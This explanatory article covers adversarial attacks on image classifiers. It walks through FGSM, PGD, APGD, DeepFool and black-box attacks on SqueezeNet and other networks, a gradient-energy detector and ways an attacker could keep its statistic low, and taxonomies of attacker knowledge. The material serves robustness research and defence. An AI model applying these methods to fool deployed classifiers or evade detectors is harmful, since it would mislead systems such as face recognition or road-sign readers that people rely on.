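The successful attacks show that the boundary lies within 16/255 of the pepper photograph and within 1/255 of the retriever photograph, measured in L∞ distance.

The 0.41 also depends on how the picture is fed to the network. In MathWorks' *imagePretrainedNetwork*, MATLAB's default SqueezeNet gives the same file a probability of 0.894 for "bell pepper". That code passes the picture in at full size, which probably explains the difference, though the two networks may also be different versions of SqueezeNet.

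### The gradient energy of the noise

Corbino made the adversarial images to test a detector. The "gradient" in its name has nothing to do with the loss: it measures how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. In its simplest form, the detector computes

T = (sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels) / (sum of squared pixel values)

In a row of four pixels with the values 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, the differences between neighboring pixels are all 0.02, so T is 0.0012/1.1256, or about 0.001. Changing the pixels by +0.06, −0.06, −0.06 and +0.06 raises the sum of squared values by only about 1%, but the differences become −0.10, 0.02 and 0.14, and T rises to 0.026. Real photographs start with a higher T because they have edges and texture, so the relative increase is much smaller.

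Corbino replaces simple differences with mimetic operators, which are formulas for derivatives on a grid that preserve certain identities of calculus. They come in several orders of accuracy, and the higher orders respond more strongly to the finest detail. The ranges in the table cover the orders he tried. The random noise was measured on the small grey image from the May version, so that row is only roughly comparable with the rest.

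| Change of up to 16 levels | T relative to the clean image |
|---|---|
| Random signs (May version) | 3.6 to 4.2 times |
| FGSM | 4.1 to 5.0 times |
| PGD | 1.9 to 2.2 times |
| Smooth wave pattern | within 1% |

The smooth pattern, used as the control, has the same maximum amplitude as the attacks but varies gradually across the picture, so neighbouring pixels change almost equally. With random signs, two neighbours move in opposite directions half the time, which leaves their values 2ε further apart or closer together. On a grid of 128 × 128 pixels, this gives the random pattern roughly 800 times the gradient energy of the smooth one. The detector therefore responds to how much a perturbation differs between neighbouring pixels and hardly at all to its amplitude alone.

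Judged by the confidence of its wrong label, PGD was the stronger attack, but it raised T by much less. FGSM moves every value by the full 16 levels, including those that barely affect the loss. With PGD, if the derivative for a value changes sign from one step to the next, the two moves cancel, so only values whose derivative keeps its sign reach the limit.

The ratios allow a rough estimate of how much PGD's steps cancelled each other. FGSM added 3.1 to 4.0 times the clean image's T, and PGD added 0.9 to 1.2 times, about 30% as much. Gradient energy grows with the square of the perturbation, so if the two patterns were equally grainy, PGD's typical change was about √0.30 = 0.55 of FGSM's, or 9 levels instead of 16. Twenty steps of 2 levels with random signs would also give about 9. But PGD's perturbation could be larger and smoother, and T alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

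### Limits of the detector

The premise also holds on average across 5,000 images. *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) reports that the energy of clean images was concentrated in gradual, low-frequency variation, while the energy of PGD perturbations was spread almost evenly over all frequencies.

Corbino tested the detector on one image and one network. He compared each altered picture with its clean original, which a detector in actual use wouldn't have. The detector would instead need a fixed threshold, which Corbino proposes setting so that only a chosen share of a collection of clean images exceeds it. He reports no error rates for such a threshold. PGD only doubled the T of the pepper image, so a clean photograph of gravel or grass could easily have a higher T than the peppers do after the attack.

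In the May version, random signs raised T nearly as much as FGSM did, although random noise of this size rarely changes a label. A high T could therefore come from an attack or from any other fine-grained noise, such as that of a camera sensor in poor light.

Corbino warns that an attacker who knows about the detector can keep T close to its clean value by minimising it while seeking a wrong label. He expects that the attacker would then succeed less often or need a larger budget. Either effect may be small. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) describes how to confine an attack to low frequencies by masking out the rest while computing the perturbation. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded 79% of the time when confined to low frequencies and 82% when confined to high ones. Those attacks were on models that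 answer questions about images, so the figures may not apply to SqueezeNet.

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, replace the usual budget with one that weights patterns by position, frequency and orientation. The resulting perturbations concentrate their energy in particular places and frequencies instead of covering the picture with uniform grain. Kouni and colleagues did not test these perturbations against Corbino's detector, but the perturbations are evidence that an effective attack need not look like FGSM's.

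### Reproducing the result

Repeating the pepper experiment with slightly different settings may produce a different confidence, a different wrong label or no adversarial example. Corbino doesn't state which version of SqueezeNet he used, how he resized the photograph, where normalisation took place or whether he rounded the altered images to 8 bits. MATLAB's copy is version 1.1, according to MathWorks' *squeezenet*.

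The first step is to resize the image to SqueezeNet's square input size. The original file has 384 rows and 512 columns, so resizing squeezes it sideways, and the interpolation method affects every value. MathWorks' *Classify Image Using GoogLeNet* mentions cropping the top left corner as an alternative, but at SqueezeNet's input size that would keep about a quarter of the picture and might leave out some of the peppers. The attack should start from the resized image, because resizing an altered image blends neighbouring pixels and can average the perturbation away.

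The budget then has to match the scale of the values to which the code adds it.

| Range of input values | ε for 16 levels | ε for 1 level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 16 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.0039 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.0078 |

MATLAB's SqueezeNet takes values from 0 to 255 and subtracts an average inside its first layer, so the correct ε is 16. Entering 0.063, the equivalent on a scale of 0 to 1, would change each value by only a sixteenth of a level, and rounding would then erase the perturbation. The TensorFlow tutorial uses a scale of −1 to 1, so its ε of 0.1 is about 13 levels, half what it would be on a scale of 0 to 1. Some pipelines also divide each colour channel by its standard deviation before passing the image to the network. If the code adds the perturbation after that division, ε needs a different value for each channel.

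After every PGD step, the code must clip each pixel value to within 16 levels of its value in the clean image and to the valid range. If the code measured the 16 levels from the previous step's image instead, the perturbation could grow past the budget.

Rounding is easy to overlook because an attack usually runs on decimal numbers, while an image file stores pixel values as whole numbers. MathWorks recommends whole-number steps, but these avoid the problem only if the clean image's pixel values are also whole numbers, and interpolation can make them fractional. The safest check is to save the altered image, reload it and classify that copy.

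Some attack code also includes randomness. MathWorks warns that its function can return different results each time, so the network may not label the retriever a Saluki on every run. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, and trying several seeds shows whether the wrong label depends on the seed.

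## How attacks are classified: knowledge, goal and allowed change

Corbino made six choices when he attacked the pepper photograph with FGSM. Researchers classify attacks by these choices, each of which has alternatives.

| Question | FGSM on the peppers | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker know about the model? | the weights, and so the input gradient | only its scores, only its labels, or only a different model |
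| Which wrong label will do? | any (untargeted) | one chosen in advance (targeted) |
| What limits the change? | an L∞ budget of 16/255 | another norm or budget, or a search for the smallest change |
| How many steps? | one | many (iterative) |
| How many images does one perturbation serve? | one | many (universal) |
| Where does the attacker make the change? | in the image data (digital) | on an object in front of a camera (physical) |

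The axes are largely independent. When Corbino switched to PGD, for example, only the answer about steps changed.

### Goal, norm and number of steps

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, but "wrong" can be defined in several ways. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, compares the new label with the correct label of the original image. It also mentions two alternatives, which compare the new label with the label the model gave the original image or with the correct label of the altered image. All three definitions give the same result for the peppers, because SqueezeNet labelled the original image correctly and the altered image still shows peppers. If SqueezeNet had labelled the original image "cucumber", the first definition would count the model as fooled before the attack began.

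Some attacks have goals other than the usual two. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) mentions attacks that must push the correct label out of the model's top few classes, and others that must bring a confidence score past a threshold.

Untargeted attacks are much easier than targeted ones, according to Suya and colleagues, so a success rate means little unless the goal is stated. Most algorithms work for either goal. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) lists PGD as targeted and BIM as untargeted, but Corbino's PGD attack was untargeted and MathWorks ran BIM both ways. Such labels are better read as descriptions of particular experiments than as limits of the algorithms.

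The choice of norm does not depend on what the attacker knows. Two of the attacks in *Foolbox* use only the target model's predicted label, but one minimises the L2 norm and the other the L0 norm.

Attacks can also be classified by their number of steps. Machado and colleagues call one-step attacks "sequential" and observe that iterative attacks usually find smaller and more effective perturbations but need more computation. The amount varies widely between iterative attacks. Brendel and colleagues found that, averaged over 20 images, DeepFool needed about 37 backward passes through ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000.

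### One image or many, data or objects

A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the label of most images an attacker adds it to. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the original method, which refines one perturbation over a sample of images. The attacker therefore needs a collection of typical images as well as a way to compute the perturbation. After computing it once, the attacker can add it to new photographs. The perturbations also worked on network designs other than the ones used to compute them.

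An 80% success rate is much harder to achieve with a universal attack than with FGSM, because the same perturbation has to work on 80% of images. FGSM computes a separate perturbation for each image.

In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object and a camera takes the picture. Examples from Vassilev and colleagues include printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black-and-white stickers that mislead a road sign classifier. The change has to work at different distances and angles, in different light and despite the camera's distortions. A per-pixel budget suits these attacks badly because spectacle frames, for example, can completely change the pixels they cover while leaving the rest alone. The natural limit for them is the area of the frames.

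### Four families, by the information they use

Brendel and colleagues divide attacks into four families according to what they use.

| Family | What it uses from the target | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | the input gradient | nothing |
| Score-based | the probabilities or logits for each submitted image | nothing |
| Decision-based | the label for each submitted image | for their own attack, a starting image that already gets a wrong label |
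| Transfer-based | nothing, in the basic version | a substitute model and information about the target's training data |

FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack are gradient-based. DeepFool finds the nearest decision boundary by treating the classifier as linear, and the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term based on the logits. Among score-based attacks, ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) estimates the gradient from changes in the scores, while the Square Attack uses random search. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack is decision-based. It starts from an image with a wrong label and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. HopSkipJump is a later decision-based attack that needs fewer queries.

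The first three families can be ranked by how much access to the target model they need. Anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores can read off the label, so an attacker can always use a method that needs less access than they have. Transfer-based attacks don't fit this ranking, because the attacker may have no outputs from the target but have a similar model and a million similar photographs.

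Other researchers often called gradient-based attacks "white-box" and score-based ones "oracle" attacks. Brendel and colleagues avoid both terms because they want to state explicitly what information an attack uses, which they say "oracle" doesn't convey. For example, an oracle that returns 1,000 probabilities gives an attacker far more information than one that returns only the label "doormat".

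"White-box" has a similar weakness, since it describes what the attacker could see rather than what the attack used. Brendel and colleagues attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that makes the gradient of the loss vanish. FGSM, which needs that gradient, failed, but the Boundary Attack succeeded using only the predicted labels. The results differed because the attacks used different information, even though the attacker had complete access in both cases.

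The same distinction applies to commercial services. The company Clarifai returned confidence scores with its labels, but Brendel and colleagues withheld those scores from the Boundary Attack when they tested it there, so the attack was still decision-based.

Knowing what information an attack uses also shows which simple defence might stop it. Brendel and colleagues suggest using model parts without useful gradients against gradient-based attacks, and randomness inside the model against score-based attacks. For transfer-based attacks, they suggest training on adversarial examples from several other models. They argue that attacks that use only the model's output labels are harder to stop in these ways.

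### White-box, grey-box and black-box

The box terms remain common, often alongside the four families. For example, the subtitle of *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a defence paper, refers to "black-box score-based" attacks, where "black-box" describes the attacker's access and "score-based" describes the information used.

A white-box attacker is usually defined as one who knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or a different model. Anything in between may be called grey-box, though taxonomies differ on this category.

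Vassilev and colleagues generally define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. One of their examples of a grey-box attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. But when they discuss evasion attacks, the category that covers adversarial examples, they require a white-box attacker to know only the architecture and parameters. Someone who downloads SqueezeNet without its training images is therefore a grey-box attacker under the general definition and a white-box attacker under the one for evasion attacks. FGSM never uses the training data, so it runs the same way with or without it.

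Machado and colleagues use "grey-box" differently, for an attacker who has access to the classifier but knows nothing about the defence protecting it. A white-box attacker knows both, and a black-box attacker knows neither.

Suya and colleagues call an attack black-box if the model's parameters are hidden from the attacker, even if the attacker knows the architecture or has the training data. They have no grey-box category. Vassilev and colleagues do, and they count access to data distributed like the training data as a typical grey-box assumption, so the same attack can be black-box in one paper and grey-box in the other.

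Corbino's FGSM and PGD attacks used SqueezeNet's weights but no knowledge of his detector, which makes them grey-box in the sense of Machado and colleagues. Someone who knew only the NIST definition might take "detects grey-box attacks" to mean that the attacker lacked some knowledge of SqueezeNet. Knowing the defence can make a large difference to whether an attack succeeds. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Florian Tramèr and others, who designed attacks around 13 published defences and circumvented them all.

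The meaning of "black-box" also varies. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (Idika and Akturk, 2021) uses it for an attacker who makes adversarial examples on one model and applies them to another, which is a transfer-based attack. Vassilev and colleagues name score-based and decision-based attacks as the two main black-box classes and discuss transfer separately, although their overview lists transfer among the black-box methods. A defender who assumes that black-box attackers send queries will watch for suspicious series of queries, and could miss an attacker who works entirely on a substitute model and sends only the finished image.

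### Other ways to draw the lines

Suya and colleagues replace the single scale of knowledge with four separate axes:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt;
- whether the target returns a label, scores for the top few classes or all the scores;
- how far the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data;
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

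They track ready-made models as a separate resource because an attacker can download one without having any of its training data. They also add a class of hybrid attacks, which use both a substitute model and queries to the target. These attacks do not fit neatly into the four-family scheme.

Suya and colleagues chart the field as 24 combinations of access and data, and they found no published attack for 12 of them. Several of the gaps are realistic situations. Commercial services often return scores for a few top classes, but only one attack in the survey was designed for that case. The survey also includes no attack that assumes plenty of data with partial or no overlap, though such data is easy to collect from the internet.

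The case of top scores also shows that more information doesn't always produce a better attack. In a test of targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, the classifier returned its top label and that label's probability. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to this setting and clearly beat the only earlier method, but an attack that used only the label mostly did even better. Knowing the probability can't make the attacker's task harder, so this result probably reflects how little work had gone into the setting.

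Comparing attacks from different categories can also give misleading results. ODS-RGF's developers compared it with the Square Attack, which, unlike ODS-RGF, doesn't use substitute models. Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same four substitutes. They first made adversarial examples on the substitutes, then ran the Square Attack only on the images for which those examples had failed.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
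|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after trying the substitutes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs half as many queries as an attacker with fewer resources, but about ten times as many as a simple method with the same resources.

Brendel and colleagues separate transfer-based from score-based attacks. Machado and colleagues put them in one family because both use either the target's training data or its scores to approximate a gradient. They also add a family of "approximation-based" attacks, which estimate gradients numerically, but this overlaps with the joint family. ZOO and NES (natural evolution strategies) both estimate a gradient from the target's scores, and Vassilev and colleagues list both as score-based, but Machado and colleagues put ZOO in the joint family and NES in the approximation-based one. The joint family also obscures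 a practical difference between its attacks. A service can block ZOO by no longer returning scores, but this does not stop an attacker who already has a substitute model.

Machado and colleagues also write that decision-based attacks usually query the softmax layer. That layer outputs probabilities, which would make the attacks score-based. This mistake could lead a defender to conclude wrongly that hiding the probabilities stops the Boundary Attack.

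Sources similarly disagree about a well-known attack by Nicolas Papernot and others, who trained a substitute on images they had made and the target had classified. Vassilev and colleagues describe the queries as score-based. Brendel and colleagues say the target supplied labels, as do Idika and Akturk. If labels are enough, hiding the scores doesn't prevent an attacker from building a substitute this way.

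Idika and Akturk use only two families, gradient-based and decision-based, and credit the division to *Foolbox*. They classify eight of their 17 attacks as decision-based, including added noise, blur, reduced contrast and rotation, and describe the family as image processing. This partly fits the original meaning. An attacker who adds more and more noise until the label changes uses only the label, and Brendel and colleagues accept that a search along a random direction qualifies, though its perturbations are orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. But image processing doesn't define the family. The Boundary Attack is not a standard image filter, and someone who blurs a picture once without checking the result uses no information from the model.

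A classification of attacks should include simple filters, because real attackers use them. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation.

### Fixed budget or smallest perturbation

Attacks also differ in the problem they try to solve. With a fixed budget, the attacker looks for the greatest loss:

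maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The alternative is to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

FGSM and PGD try to maximize the classifier's loss while keeping the perturbation δ within a fixed size limit. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 looks for the smallest δ that makes the classifier output a chosen class. In both cases, x + δ must remain a valid image.

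For an attack with a fixed budget, the natural measure is the success rate, usually defined as the share of correctly classified images whose label the attack changes. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so it also counts the model's ordinary errors. If a model classifies 80% of clean images correctly and an attack changes the label of three-quarters of those, its robust accuracy is 20%. For an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, researchers report a typical distance, often the median, because a few very resistant images don't distort it.

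The two kinds of measure can rank attacks differently. Suppose two attacks each search for the smallest change to the same five images, measured as an L∞ distance in units of 1/255.

| | Smallest changes found | Median | Success within 4 steps | Success within 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3, 12, 20 | 3 | 60% | 60% |
| Attack B | 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Attack A has the better median distance and succeeds more often at a budget of 4 steps, but B succeeds more often at 8. A full list of distances gives the success rate at every budget, while a single run at a fixed budget gives only the rate for that budget. Suya and colleagues observe a similar difference among attacks that query neural networks. Attacks that estimate gradients are better at minimising the perturbation, while those that don't tend to do better within a fixed budget, especially in L∞.

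Researchers can also adapt an attack designed for one problem to the other. To compare FGSM with smallest-perturbation attacks, Brendel and colleagues searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM still changed the label. They measured each perturbation by its squared L2 length divided by the number of values, and took the median over all images. The median for FGSM was about 10⁻⁶ on three ImageNet networks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical change of 0.001, or a quarter of a step. Corbino's FGSM moved every value by 16 steps, apart from clipping, which gives about 0.004 on the same squared measure, roughly 4,000 times as much. Most of that gap arises because Corbino was solving the fixed-budget problem, which gives no reason to use less than the whole budget.

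The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the input gradient, as FGSM and PGD do, although *AdvScan* (2026) contrasts it with "gradient-based methods such as FGSM and PGD". It differs from them because it normally minimises the perturbation, while they keep the perturbation within a fixed budget. Corbino notes that the Carlini–Wagner attack can also run at a fixed L∞ budget.

### Nine attacks on the axes

The table shows the usual form of each attack. It leaves out whether the perturbation is digital or physical and whether it is made for one image or many, because all nine attacks normally compute a separate digital perturbation for each image.

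| Attack | Access | Information used | Goal | Norm | Steps | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | white-box | gradient | either | L∞ | one | fixed budget |
| PGD | white-box | gradient | either | L∞, L2 | many | fixed budget |
| DeepFool | white-box | gradient | untargeted | L2 | many | smallest change |
| Carlini–Wagner | white-box | gradient | either | L0, L2, L∞ | many | smallest change |
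| ZOO | black-box | scores | either | L2 | many | smallest change |
| Square Attack | black-box | scores | either | L∞, L2 | many | fixed budget |
| Boundary Attack | black-box | label | either | L2 | many | smallest change |
| HopSkipJump | black-box | label | either | L2, L∞ | many | smallest change |
| Substitute-model attacks | black-box | gradient of another model | either | any | one or many | either |

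The last row leaves the norm, number of steps and problem open because they depend on which of the four white-box attacks the attacker runs on the substitute model.

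## Iterative gradient attacks: fixed budget and smallest change

FGSM takes one large step based on the gradient of the loss at the original image. If the gradient changes along the way, part of that step barely raises the loss or even lowers it. An iterative attack avoids this by taking shorter steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM with a small step size α:

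x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

The clip function keeps each value within ε of its original value and within the valid range of 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one level. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels and 20 for a budget of 16. This is always more than ε, so a value whose derivative keeps its sign can reach the limit.

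On ImageNet, an untargeted attack often produces an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version of BIM. It targets the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the clean image, and changes the image to lower the loss for that class.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the network Inception v3 and budgets from 2 to 128 levels. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then fell little further until the budget passed 32 levels. It approached zero only near 128 levels, where people could no longer recognise the images either. BIM was more effective than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels, but larger budgets did not improve it. The least-likely-class version made the network misclassify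 most images even at fairly small budgets.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the same kind of attack as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under a constraint. Written for the perturbation, the update is

δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δₖ, y)))

The projection Π replaces a perturbation that exceeds the budget with the nearest one that doesn't. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.)

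Under an L∞ budget, projecting means clipping each value separately, so the update is the same as BIM's. Under an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget. With a budget of 2.5, for example, the perturbation (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (1.5, 2).

In practice, the main difference from BIM is that Mądry and colleagues start at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. The attacker can then restart from other random points and keep the best result for each image, so an image counts as robust only if every run fails.

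A random start can move pixel values in the wrong direction, so the steps have to cover more distance. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8. With those steps, a pixel that starts 8 levels below its original value can get no further than 6 levels above it. For their strongest test they used 20 steps, as Corbino did on the peppers.

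Mądry and colleagues also used restarts to study the loss inside the budget. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points would be, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD does, but acknowledged that there could be isolated higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find.

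Even if the conjecture holds, a single run of PGD may not be enough. The table gives the accuracy of the paper's two PGD-trained networks under attack, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
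| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Accuracy falls whenever the attacker does more work, so each figure is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

For very small networks, the true accuracy under attack can be found. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used mixed-integer programming, which can prove that an image has no adversarial example within the budget. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, a small PGD-trained network had 97.66% accuracy under a PGD attack and a proven accuracy of 96.7%. PGD therefore missed an adversarial example for at most about one image in a hundred. The proofs took too long at a budget of 0.3 and for networks trained on larger datasets.

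### Auto-PGD and the choice of loss

PGD with a fixed step size jumps over narrow peaks of the loss if the steps are large, and may not get far enough from a bad start if they are small. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which changes the step size during the run. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of an L∞ budget, and APGD checks progress at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, the first checkpoints are at steps 22, 41 and 57.

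APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

- fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size was already the same there.

After halving the step size, it resumes from the best image so far. It also uses momentum, so each move keeps part of the direction of the previous one. The attacker only has to choose the number of steps.

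Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 defended networks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

Cross-entropy can fail as the loss for an attack when the network is very confident in the correct class. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are computed from the class probabilities, and in this case they are all close to zero. PGD can still use a tiny gradient because its step depends only on the sign of each derivative. But if the correct class's logit is 120 ahead of the others, the other classes' probabilities are too small for the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, and the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD's step doesn't change the image.

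A defender can cause this without improving the network. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any label, but it turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 200 and stops an attack that uses cross-entropy.

Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the problem by leaving out the softmax. For an untargeted attack, it is the largest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class. Croce and Hein divide this difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For the toy classifier's logits of 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct, the DLR loss is (1 − 3)/(3 − 0) = −0.67, and it stays the same if every logit is multiplied by 100.

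Under APGD, average accuracy across the 43 networks was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the Carlini–Wagner loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and at most 5% better. Changing only the loss can therefore make a robust-looking network look much weaker.

### Networks that only resist one step

An attacker with a budget above 0.5 on the 0–1 scale can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier can't tell them apart. Mądry and colleagues describe an earlier study whose network apparently kept 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7. That can't have been its true robust accuracy, and the study had tested only FGSM.

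A network trained on FGSM examples can be misleading in the same way. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255, then attacked them using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8 levels | 85.3% | 44.0% |
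| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 levels | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 levels | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The zeros result from what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes moderately robust at first, then loses all its robustness to PGD within one or two epochs (passes through the training images).

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured one such collapse around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. If tested with FGSM alone, the network would have seemed about twice as robust as before.

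The cause is how the gradient varies within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.95, which is almost parallel, before the collapse to 0.05 afterwards. The gradient at the original image then carried almost no information about the loss a few pixel levels away.

Suppose the loss rises from 0.2 to 3 as a pixel value moves by 4 levels, then drops to 0.1 at 8 levels. FGSM moves the pixel straight to 8 levels, where the loss is lower than at the start, while PGD with steps of one level stays near the peak at 4. Wong and colleagues observed something similar in real networks. After a collapse, PGD's perturbations tended to lie between zero and the limit, whereas in a robust network most of them lay close to the limit.

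Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied the collapse in a tiny network with a single layer of four filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. They traced it to one filter that became an edge detector during training and strongly amplified fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the similarity of the gradients from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they found no single filter responsible for the collapse.

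Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM moves every value by the full budget or not at all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples with every value pushed to the limit of the budget. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety inside the budget was unnecessary.

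They argue that a random start works because it makes the average perturbation shorter. With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 10, the average perturbation has about the same L2 length as if every value had moved by 7 levels. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no random start did almost as well, at 45.4% compared with 45.6%, both with early stopping. Training with a random start still collapsed at a budget of 10 levels, so it is only a limited remedy.

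*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that successful FGSM training recovers from the collapse rather than avoiding it. In its main test, training without a random start switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed, and the network regained its robustness each time. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start postponed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. All three later papers agree that the random start does not solve the problem.

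Checking for a collapse takes little computation. Wong and colleagues found that five PGD steps on a single batch of training images were enough to reveal one.

### The nearest boundary in two dimensions

Other iterative attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For a linear classifier, this perturbation has an exact formula. Take an image of two values and a score that is positive for the current label and negative for the other. Let the score now be 2 and the weights be 3 and 4, so that the perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes it to

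s = 2 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂

The decision boundary is the line where s = 0, and the attacker wants the nearest point on it. (Any slightly longer perturbation in the same direction changes the label.)

In L2, the shortest path to a line is perpendicular to it, which here means along the weight vector. That vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so moving one unit against it lowers the score by 5. The boundary is therefore 2/5 = 0.4 away, and the perturbation is −0.4 · (3/5, 4/5) = (−0.24, −0.32).

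In L∞, only the larger of the two changes counts, so the attacker may as well change both values equally. Lowering each by d lowers the score by 3d + 4d = 7d, which reaches the boundary at d = 2/7, or about 0.286. This is the FGSM step with the smallest budget that works. In L0, the attacker changes only one value, and the second is the better choice because its weight is larger.

| Norm to minimise | Perturbation | L∞ size | L2 size | Values changed |
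|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.286, −0.286) | 0.286 | 0.404 | 2 |
| L2 | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.32 | 0.4 | 2 |
| L0 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With more values, the L2 distance is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, and the L∞ distance is the score divided by the sum of their absolute values.

### DeepFool: linearise and repeat

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extend the L2 calculation to networks by treating the logits as linear near the current image. With many classes there are many boundaries, one for each wrong class k. In the form given by *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the estimated distance to each is

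dₖ = |zₖ − zᵧ| / ‖∇zₖ − ∇zᵧ‖₂

Here y is the original label and the gradients are with respect to the pixel values. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance and moves that far along ∇zₖ − ∇zᵧ. If the label hasn't changed, it computes new gradients and repeats. The original version then enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to push the image past the boundary.

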